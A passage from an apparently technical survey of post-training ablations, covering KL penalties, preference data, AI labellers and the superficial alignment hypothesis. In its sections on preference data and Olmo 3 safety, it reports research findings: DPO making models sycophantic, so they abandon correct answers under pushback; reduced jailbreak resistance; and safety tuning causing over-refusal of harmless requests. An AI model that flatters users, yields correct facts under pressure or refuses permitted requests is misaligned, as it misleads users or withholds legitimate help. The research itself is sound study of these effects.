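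The penalty may also preserve behaviour that the reward does not measure, and accuracy would miss this benefit too. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that post-trained models fine-tuned on school mathematics, with a wide range of settings, scored lower on safety and helpfulness the further they moved from their starting point. An ablation that tested only mathematics would not have detected this. Chen and colleagues did include two safety tests among their measures of forgetting, which makes their null result more reassuring, but they averaged these with the other tasks, which could partly hide a loss on safety.

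*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways to stop a 3-billion-parameter model from losing its reading comprehension and translation skills during RLHF. The methods worked, but they also reduced how much reward the model gained, and the team reached similar conclusions about the KL penalty with PPO. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a better balance between old skills and reward than nearly all the alternatives. This suggests that the penalty may be replaceable for preserving old skills, even when the reward comes from a learned model.

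### Did the penalty ever repair a wrong reward?

Some critics think that a KL penalty addresses the wrong problem. Wang and colleagues argue that keeping the model close to a reference can suppress real improvements, and distracts from the question of what the model should be optimising. The exact solution supports them. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{\,(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

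If the reward model wrongly scores flattery two points above a clear answer, training raises the odds of flattery relative to the clear answer by a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. At $\beta = 1$, the factor is 7.4. A larger $\beta$ brings it closer to 1, but no positive value makes training favour the clear answer. The penalty limits good and bad changes alike because it does not depend on the quality of the answers.

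KL divergence is also a crude measure of danger. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model greatly increase divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change could substantially alter its behaviour. They also found that picking the best of many samples reaches a given level of optimisation with far less divergence than reinforcement learning, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

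This argues strongly against treating the penalty as a solution, but less strongly for leaving it out. The penalty is for reward model errors that developers have not found, since they would correct the ones they knew about. Attempts to correct errors can also fail. In Wang's experiment, training on the average of several reward models peaked at 0.94 on the judge's scale, lower than the 1.27 that GRPO reached with a single reward model.

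Wang and colleagues' own method did better, with a peak of 1.43. It adds a bonus for responses that the reward model rates highly but the model still rarely gives, which discourages the model from concentrating on a single response. The size of the bonus depends on the KL divergence from the starting model, on the reasoning that the reward model becomes less reliable as that divergence grows. So they still needed to measure how far the model had moved, even though they removed the penalty from the objective.

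## What happens when preference data is cut, weakened or replaced?

Researchers have cut the number of preference pairs, filled the pairs with worse responses, and taken the labels from AI models instead of people, often with little effect on benchmark scores. But preference information can also reach a model indirectly, because the AI judge or the model that wrote the SFT responses may itself have been trained on human preferences.

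### Cutting the data in Tülu 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) trained its 8-billion-parameter model on 271,409 preference pairs. Four models from a pool responded to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team used the response with the highest average rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

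The effect of shrinking a preference dataset depends on whether the cut removes prompts or only extra pairs of responses to the same prompts. UltraFeedback has four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. By pairing these responses in more ways, one team made sets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. The largest set gave about the same average score as the smallest, so five sixths of its pairs were dispensable. But adding new prompts brought noticeable gains on several benchmarks.

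The exact mix of prompts made little difference. The 14 mixes the team lists had average scores between 60.5 and 62.3. For comparison, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that DPO on the full dataset raised the SFT model's average from 57.2 to 63.0.

Training settings mattered more. Lambert's team took an early SFT checkpoint that scored 55.7 and trained it on UltraFeedback with 11 combinations of algorithm and settings. Scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, and only two combinations beat the starting score. A team that tried only one of the other nine could have concluded that preference data was useless.

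### Learning from two weak responses

Geng's team kept Tülu 3's prompts but removed every strong model from the preference data. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote all the preferred responses and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote all the rejected ones. The larger model's response always counted as better, so nobody judged individual responses. The table shows the results of DPO on Tülu 3's SFT model. The general score averages 11 benchmarks, and the safety score averages six others.

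| Preference data | General score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | General score after DPO | Safety score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 57.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 89.3 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 85.5 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many models, mostly stronger | 63.0 | 87.3 |

The pairs from Qwen 3B worked as well as the original data, although Qwen 3B was hardly better than the model being trained. Geng and colleagues use the term "delta learning" to describe how a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it could already write responses as good as either.

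They illustrated the idea with a simple feature, the number of bold headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B initially averaged 5.9. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO moved the average in the direction of the preference and past the number in the preferred responses. Preferring three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading, and reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the average was almost unchanged at 6.1.

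A simplified mathematical model shows why this can work for quality as well. Represent the ideal model by a vector $\theta^*$ of length 1, and the models that wrote the preferred and rejected responses by vectors $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, also of length 1. In Geng's version, which uses logistic regression, preference training moves the student on average in the direction

$$\theta_c - \theta_r.$$

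If $\theta_c$ is closer to the ideal than $\theta_r$, this direction has a positive component along $\theta^*$, even if both teachers are weak. Their errors could still make the student worse, but with many dimensions, random errors rarely align with the student's. If the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

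Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairs of Qwen 2.5 models and found that larger differences in quality helped only up to a point. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. They suspect that DPO was then lowering the probability of responses already better than the student's own.

These results suggest that preference data doesn't need strong responses, at least for this student and these benchmarks. Individual labels look dispensable too. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen 3B pairs, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and the model trained on its labels scored 62.9, compared with 63.4 under the size rule. But preference information was still present, because Alibaba had already used preference training on its Qwen instruct models. The larger model's advantage probably includes being better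 at what that training rewarded. Tülu 3's SFT data also included responses from GPT-4o.

### What else a model learns from the pairs

Suppose that one model, C, writes every preferred response and another, R, writes every rejected one. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that they write response $y$. Given two responses, one from each model, the odds that $y_1$ is the one from C are

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}.$$

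The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same odds if the reward is $r(y) = \ln\big(p_C(y)/p_R(y)\big)$. DPO on such pairs therefore rewards anything that C does more often than R, whether or not it improves the response.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that training a model to prefer a larger model's responses to a smaller one's can make it more sycophantic. They asked models factual questions that they answered correctly, objected to the answers, and counted how often the models switched to wrong ones. Olmo 3 7B switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. In nearly half of its DPO pairs, the preferred response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger Qwen switched 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO on those pairs alone raised Olmo's rate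 to 35%, while DPO on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%.

A developer would have had trouble spotting this in the data. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and the model didn't wrongly back down in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. SFT on the preferred responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect came from the contrast between the two models.

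On Tülu 3's prompts, the original preference data slightly lowered the SFT model's sycophancy, while Qwen3 pairs more than doubled it. None of the 11 benchmarks in Geng's comparison tests whether a model backs down when a user objects, so replacement data could match the original on all of them and still produce a more sycophantic model.

The safety scores in the table above show a similar problem. DPO on the Qwen 3B pairs barely changed how often the model refused plainly harmful requests, but lowered its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the pairs may have favoured the less resistant model. But the original data also lowered the safety score, so the prompts shared by both datasets may be part of the cause.

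### Replacing human labellers with AI

Many developers now have an AI model choose the better response, as Lambert and colleagues did with GPT-4o. In Ivison's comparison of five datasets, the two with AI labels gave better results than the three with human judgements, although their prompts and responses also differed. For a closer comparison, Lambert's team took the prompts from HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, two datasets with human ratings, and used their own pipeline to produce new responses and labels. DPO worked better on the new versions, but the responses had changed along with the labels, so we cannot tell how much the AI labels contributed.

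Replacing human labellers with a model seldom removes human preferences, because the model has usually been trained on them. OpenAI has used human comparisons to train its assistants since InstructGPT, so when GPT-4o rates a response for helpfulness, its rating partly reflects what earlier labellers preferred. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used AI labels for harmlessness, but it kept human labels for helpfulness and started from an assistant already trained with RLHF.

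Lambert's team also compared five AI judges on the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses. Models trained on their labels had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3, so the choice among these judges hardly matters. But OpenAI and Meta had trained all five judges on human preferences, so the comparison doesn't show whether a judge needs that training. A better test would use a base model as the judge, with the same written criteria. If its labels worked as well, preference training would look unnecessary for a judge, though the base model's training data would still include many human opinions about good and bad writing.

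### Preferences carried by SFT data

Preference information can enter a recipe that has no preference stage. Suppose labellers favour short accounts of the Moon landing, and a developer uses their choices to train an assistant. A second developer then uses the assistant's responses for SFT of another model. The second model will also learn to give short accounts, although it never trained on a preference pair.

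This is because, in the exact solution from the first section, the reward helps determine how often the ideal assistant gives each response. SFT on enough of that assistant's responses would reproduce those probabilities, including the reward's effect on them. With less data, SFT reproduces them less accurately, but the resulting model still favours what the labellers favoured.

Several well-known recipes draw on preferences indirectly, through the responses they train on. Alpaca and Vicuna, two open chatbots from early 2023, were fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA on responses from OpenAI models that had been through RLHF. Ettinger and colleagues list OpenThoughts3, a 2025 recipe for reasoning models, as having no preference tuning, but its responses come from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which was trained partly on scores from a reward model. Even LIMA, discussed in the next section, took some of its thousand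 examples from highly voted answers on web forums.

Olmo 3 also picked up preference information through SFT, before its DPO stage. The chat and safety responses in the reasoning version's SFT data came from DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, started from that SFT model and trained on further responses, many of them from GPT-4.1. The 2.2 points lost when the Olmo team left DPO out of the reasoning recipe measure how much explicit pairs added to preferences the model had already learned by imitation. The same applies to Bhaskar's SFT-only models, which imitated Gemini or GPT-4.1-mini. Olmo 3's small loss is therefore weak evidence that preference information is dispensable.

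How much a model learns of another model's preferences by imitating its responses probably depends on the prompts. OpenThoughts3 consists of mathematics, coding and science problems, which give the model writing the responses little reason to refuse. OpenThinker3 7B, which was trained on this data, scored 31.6 for safety in the Olmo team's tests, while the reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored 65.8 after SFT. The two models differ in many other ways, but the gap is consistent with imitation transferring only the preferences that the training responses display.

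### Safety at each stage of Olmo 3

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether released checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B refuse harmful requests, using 436 requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. The models answered each request once, and an AI judge counted an answer as unsafe if it gave substantive help. The last column shows the Olmo team's own safety score, where higher is better.

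| Checkpoint (Instruct version) | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate | Olmo team's safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | – |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 89.5 |
| After DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 89.9 |
| Final model | 3.9% | 9.8% | 87.6 |

Nearly all of the safety improvement had appeared by the end of SFT, and DPO then made the model somewhat less safe. DPO added only about ten unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, but it nearly doubled the rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate. It also raised both rates in the reasoning version. The Olmo team's own safety score shows no such decline at this size, although it fell from 92.1 to 88.9 when the team applied DPO to the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model.

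DPO does not always have this effect. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, gave several models extra SFT on safety data and then DPO on pairs sampled from the models. For Olmo 3 7B, SFT cut the success rate of harmful requests across 60 languages from 21.5% to 4.3%, and DPO cut it to 2.9%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 1.7% to 2.0% after DPO. The effect of DPO on safety seems to depend on which pairs developers use, much as its effect on sycophancy did.

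### Why successive checkpoints are not an ablation

The 36-point fall on SORRY-Bench between the base model and the SFT checkpoint is the combined effect of many changes, so the Olmo figures don't show that SFT made the model safe or that DPO was unnecessary for safety. Instruct SFT used 2.15 million prompts, about 110,000 of them from safety datasets, and the reasoning SFT before it had used about 90,000 more safety prompts. Latif and colleagues also changed the test format, giving the base model plain text to continue and the later checkpoints a chat template.

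It is also closer to a solo effect than a removal effect, because nobody ran the later stages without SFT. The DPO data included about 27,000 prompts from the same safety datasets. These prompts might have taught the model to refuse if SFT had not already done so, but with only 3.0% of answers still unsafe, there was little left to improve. The table shows a removal effect for only one of the three stages, the final round of reinforcement learning. Without it, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench would have been 5.3% instead of 3.9%.

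A proper ablation would remove the safety prompts from both rounds of SFT, leave the other data unchanged, and repeat DPO and reinforcement learning. A final unsafe rate far above 3.9% would show that the later stages could not compensate for the missing SFT safety data. If the rate stayed near 3.9%, the team would need another run with the safety prompts removed from DPO as well. A large rise in that run would mean that the safety data in SFT and DPO had been redundant with each other. If the rate still stayed low, both would look dispensable, unless the model had learned to refuse from the remaining chat responses. To check, the team would have to remove refusals from those responses too.

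The unsafe rate alone would not be enough to evaluate these runs, because the judge also counts evasive or useless answers as safe. A low rate could mean that the model refuses harmful requests or merely that it answers them badly. The Olmo team also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. The version rewarded for general chat gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of SORRY-Bench requests, more than the base model did. The version rewarded for following precise instructions did so for only 10.3%, though safety was not the goal of its training. The ablation would therefore also have to test whether the model still helps with harmless requests, including ones that resemble harmful ones. In Neuwinger and colleagues' experiments, safety SFT raised Olmo's refusal rate on such harmless requests from 2.7% to 28.4%, and DPO lowered it only to 19.8%.

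## Can a prompted or lightly tuned base model match an RLHF model?

Some researchers start with a base model and add as little as possible to make it behave like an assistant, whereas an ablation removes something from a finished recipe. They have tried a prompt, a thousand training examples and three hand-written rules. On some tests, the resulting models perform close enough to RLHF models to suggest that RLHF does very little.

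### The hypothesis and its first tests

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) states the usual form of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining. Alignment, which here includes both SFT and RLHF, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". For example, a base model asked about the Moon landing might continue with an encyclopedia entry, an exam paper, a forum argument or a patient explanation. On this view, it can already write all four, and alignment only teaches it to choose the explanation. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align it.

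OpenAI had already compared RLHF with prompting in its 2022 evaluation of InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the responses of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples before each request. Since 50% would mean a tie, the prompt closed about two fifths of the gap. Even this baseline used preference information, because the team tested several prompts and chose the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model score.

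Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses, without preference pairs or reinforcement learning. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA's response was judged at least as good 58% of the time against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples.

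These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so people preferred GPT-4's response 57% of the time. The win over DaVinci003 is also hard to interpret, because the two models differ in both base model and post-training, and a better base model can make up for weaker post-training. To isolate the effect of RLHF, the study would have needed to compare LIMA with a version of LLaMA 65B trained with RLHF.

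### Three examples and a system prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, did no training. They first looked at where base and tuned models differ. They used greedy decoding to generate responses to 1,000 prompts from Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the response so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and warnings. The two models differed most in the first few tokens of a response, which matters especially for safety.

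The agreement overstates how closely the base model would match the chat model on its own. The base model always saw the chat model's words up to that point, so every disagreement was corrected before the next token. At this rate, a response of 200 tokens would contain about 45 disagreements, and if they fell at random, a base model left to itself would depart from the chat model's response by about the fifth token. Even a small number of changes can be hard to find. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, while the other 5% could be very hard to work out.

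Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt called URIAL, about 1,000 tokens long. It opens with general instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, followed by three sample requests with answers. GPT-4 rated responses to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, including helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT rated the safety of responses to 200 harmful ones. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5:

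| Model | Base model, no examples | Base model, plain examples | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 3.18 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | – | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | – | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |

This comparison is better than LIMA's because each row holds the base model fixed. URIAL beat the tuned version in two of the three rows, although the tuned Mistral had been trained only with SFT.

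### A borrowed style

Lin and colleagues based URIAL's prompt on assistants that had already been through RLHF. They took the general instructions from Llama 2 Chat's system prompt and modelled the example answers on those of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Two of the three answers open with a greeting, give a numbered list and close with a summary or an offer of further help. The team suggests that ChatGPT often writes lists because human feedback trained its reward model to score them highly. The third answer declines to help torture a friend who stole some money, and offers sympathy and advice instead.

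For Llama 2 7B, plain examples raised the average rating by 0.28 points and URIAL raised it by 1.43, so most of URIAL's gain depended on the restyled answers and the instructions. This comparison gives a rough estimate of how much the style contributed. URIAL is therefore a case of substitution. RLHF taught ChatGPT a style that people like, the researchers put that style into a prompt, and the prompt gave another model some of the benefit of RLHF.

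LIMA's training examples contain no text from an AI assistant, but the team selected and edited them to sound like one. They took only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, and dropped any that were very short, very long, in the first person or dependent on other answers. They wrote other answers themselves in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Thirteen of these partly or fully refuse a harmful request. The small training set therefore contains much human judgement about what makes a good response, as a preference dataset does. The team also picked the final checkpoint by hand, using 50 more prompts.

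### Training on answers alone, or on poems

Hewitt and colleagues found that base models can learn to follow instructions by training on responses alone, without the instructions they answer. They fine-tuned base models on LIMA's examples with the prompts deleted, and compared each with a model fine-tuned from the same base on the complete examples. A language model judged the responses, and a 50% win rate would mean the two models were equally good.

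| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without prompts | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Leaving out the prompts did little harm because the base models could already match responses to requests. Given a request, Llama 2 7B assigned a higher probability to the matching response than to a response from another example 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. Fine-tuning mainly made the models more likely to write a response rather than some other continuation.

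A model trained on the 571 poems still gave general answers to requests that had nothing to do with poetry. This result is harder to explain as borrowed style, because poets such as Shakespeare did not write like ChatGPT. Training on chess games did not work, because the model just produced more chess games. Instructions in the pretraining data could also explain this behavior, but the OLMo developers did not knowingly include any, and their model gave similar results.

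To see how simple the necessary change could be, Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the base model's probability for each next token $w$ by a score from hand-written rules:

$$p(w\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\mathrm{base}}(w\mid x)\; p_{\mathrm{rules}}(w\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the text so far and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. One rule makes the response more likely to end as it grows longer, another penalises tokens that it has already used, and the last adjusts 15 particular tokens everywhere. It makes "I" less likely, for instance, because base models often use it to begin a mistaken refusal. With these rules Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons. Dropping one rule at a time lowered the rate by 14.0, 10.1 or 8.1 points, which together exceed the 22.0 points that all three had added. The rules are therefore complementary.

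These results show that some instruction-following is easy to obtain from a base model. They are much weaker evidence about RLHF, because every comparison was against a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on a thousand SFT examples. Winning about a quarter of comparisons against such a model is far from matching a finished assistant.

### Recovering a tuned model's answers

A stricter test is whether a base model can produce the same answers as its tuned version. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tried this with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on open-ended questions. They measured the overlap between two responses as the number of distinct words found in both, divided by the number of distinct words found in either. If two responses each use 100 distinct words and share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.

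On one set of questions, two responses from Llama 2 Chat to the same question had an average overlap of 0.34, while the base model with the best prompt had an overlap of 0.33 with the chat model. On a second set, about controversial topics, the figures were 0.36 and 0.31. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment captures useful behaviour the base model already has but does not extend it.

However, the comparison favours the base model. The chat figure is an average over pairs of responses, while the base figure uses the closest of five attempts. The best prompts also included a GPT-4 summary of the response that the base model was supposed to match. The summary supplies many of the words, and deciding what to put in an answer is arguably part of what a model learns in post-training. Lake and colleagues reason that if a prompt can consistently bring out a capacity, the model has that capacity.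 That is fair as a claim about what the base model can write, but someone without access to the chat model would have no summary to put in the prompt.

They also studied what tuning removes. A single response from Llama 2 Chat often covered points that the base model spread over several attempts, and most of what the chat model left out was unhelpful. On controversial yes-or-no questions, the base model usually took one side, while the chat model usually presented both. This fits the picture of alignment as selection, but presenting both sides changes an answer's content as well as its format.

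### Follow-up questions and newer models

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko et al., 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench. In this benchmark, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each response out of 10.

| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
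| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

In the first turn, URIAL kept its lead on two models that Lin and colleagues had used, but it fell behind by a point or more on the other three. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the 70-billion-parameter base model with URIAL gained only 0.1 points, while Meta's tuned version gained 1.6. URIAL may therefore have succeeded in 2023 partly because the tuned models of the time were weak.

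The second turn was much worse, with a gap of 3.4 points for Llama 3 70B and 4.0 for GPT-4. This may be partly because each of URIAL's examples contains only one question and answer. When Zhao and colleagues added follow-ups to the examples, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the original examples and adding three two-turn ones instead raised it to 6.43, or to 6.71 when the prompt also labelled the two kinds of example. That was still about a point below the tuned version's 7.73. Fine-tuning on more single-turn examples raised second-turn scores, but putting more of the same examples in the prompt lowered them.

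Zhao and colleagues also found that URIAL's success depended partly on how the model picked its tokens. Lin and colleagues always chose the likeliest token, with a penalty for repetition much like one of Hewitt's three rules. With those settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 in the first turn with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. When Zhao and colleagues let the base model sample more freely, its scores fell sharply, while the tuned model's hardly changed. Tuning had made the model reliable under a wide range of settings, which a test with one favourable setting would not show.

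Another experiment supports Hewitt's finding about missing prompts. Giving Mistral the three URIAL answers without their questions worked almost as well as giving it both (6.94 against 6.99). Pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered the score to 5.04, below the 6.52 Mistral scored without examples in that experiment.

### Skills that a new style does not supply

The chat ratings in these studies may hide differences in skill. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction-following and questions that take several steps to answer. The score $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

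$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ is a constant for each model and task. Every tenfold increase in data therefore multiplies the score by the same factor. Gains become more expensive, but in the range they tested there was no point at which a small set had done all the work. The law must fail eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the models' mistakes on mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting errors largely stopped falling after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

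They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and, separately, on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses to those problems, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time. A judge's preferences are poor evidence that two models are equally capable if the judge can overlook so large a difference in accuracy. Human judges might have noticed more of the wrong answers, but the evaluation of URIAL also relied mainly on a model, GPT-4.

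Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from skill inside the network. They froze all of a base model except its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They then trained that layer to imitate the chat model's probabilities. The adjusted model can choose its words differently, but everything it computes before the last step stays the same. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

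| Version | GSM8K accuracy | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | Harm score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA | 5.8% | 42% | 4.63 |
| With URIAL | 4.9% | 41% | 1.29 |
| Last layer retrained | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |

Across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, retraining the last layer recovered 58% of the chat version's gain in mathematics, 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA and all of its gain in safety. In one example of the shortfall in mathematics, the retrained model was asked for the total cost of some pastries. It copied the chat model's orderly steps and worked out the three subtotals correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

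Calling the recovered part superficial is questionable. The last layer of Llama 2 7B is a shallow part of the network, but it contains about 131 million parameters. The chat model's probabilities also served as the training target, so the experiment shows that the last layer can store some of the effects of RLHF, but not that a model can acquire them without RLHF.

The LIMA row is more worrying for anyone hoping to replace RLHF with a few examples. Fine-tuning on LIMA made responses to harmful requests more harmful than the base model's, probably because the model had become better at following instructions. Zhou and colleagues had tested their 65-billion-parameter model on 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its responses safe, but only six of the ten responses to prompts with malicious intent. Their main comparison with RLHF models measured overall preference, so it could not show how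 the models differed in safety.

### Base models ahead in mathematics

A more recent result seems to favour base models even on reasoning. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (January 2026), Munjal, Christophe and colleagues gave models 20 attempts at each GSM8K problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Without worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% of the problems and the tuned version solved 58.2%. Moonshot AI's much larger Kimi K2 showed a similar gap, 98.9% to 67.6%.

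Most of this gap probably comes from how the models were tested. The base models' 20 attempts each began with a different token, which produces varied solutions. The tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, so low that their 20 attempts would have been nearly identical. A model that gets each attempt right 11% of the time would solve 90% of the problems with 20 independent attempts, but only 11% with 20 identical ones.

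The tuned models also had to put their reasoning and answer into a strict data format, while a separate small model extracted the answers from the base models' free text. With eight worked examples in the prompt, tuned Llama 3 70B rose to 91.5%, against 95.4% for the base model, so it could clearly do the mathematics. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge leaving identical sampling for future work.

They report that base models also won on a set of medical calculations, but those figures need checking because two base models from different developers have identical scores in six of the seven categories. The GSM8K results show that base models can often produce a right answer in at least one of many attempts, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would suggest. This does not establish that a user who asks once would be better off with the base model.

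### The length of the shortest program

By this point, supporters and critics of the hypothesis were partly arguing about definitions. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replace "knowledge" and "format" with a quantity researchers can estimate: the amount of information needed to adapt a model to a task.

A task $T$ consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability for each input, and a rule that scores an output. For GSM8K, the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches it:

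$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge \delta\}$$

A program that solved 70% of school word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it would have to deal with English, arithmetic and a good deal of everyday knowledge. Now let the program use a language model's weights $\theta$ without counting them towards its length:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta) = \min_P\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge \delta\}$$

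where $P_\theta$ is a program with access to those weights. In this form, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that for many useful tasks the first quantity is large and the second is small.

No method can calculate the shortest length in general, but the length of any program that reaches the target score is an upper bound on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore looked for short programs of three kinds, corresponding to earlier arguments for the hypothesis. Some contain a prompt, as URIAL does. Others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering, as in LIMA. The longest contain changes to the model's weights.

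The team shortened the prompts and examples by compressing them with the language model itself. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. Text that the model predicts with high probability therefore adds almost nothing to the compressed length, which mostly reflects what the model doesn't predict well.

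Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. The team mostly used checkpoints from before midtraining, so the instructions in Olmo 3's midtraining data probably do not explain the result. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as many, and much longer programs did not substantially improve accuracy.

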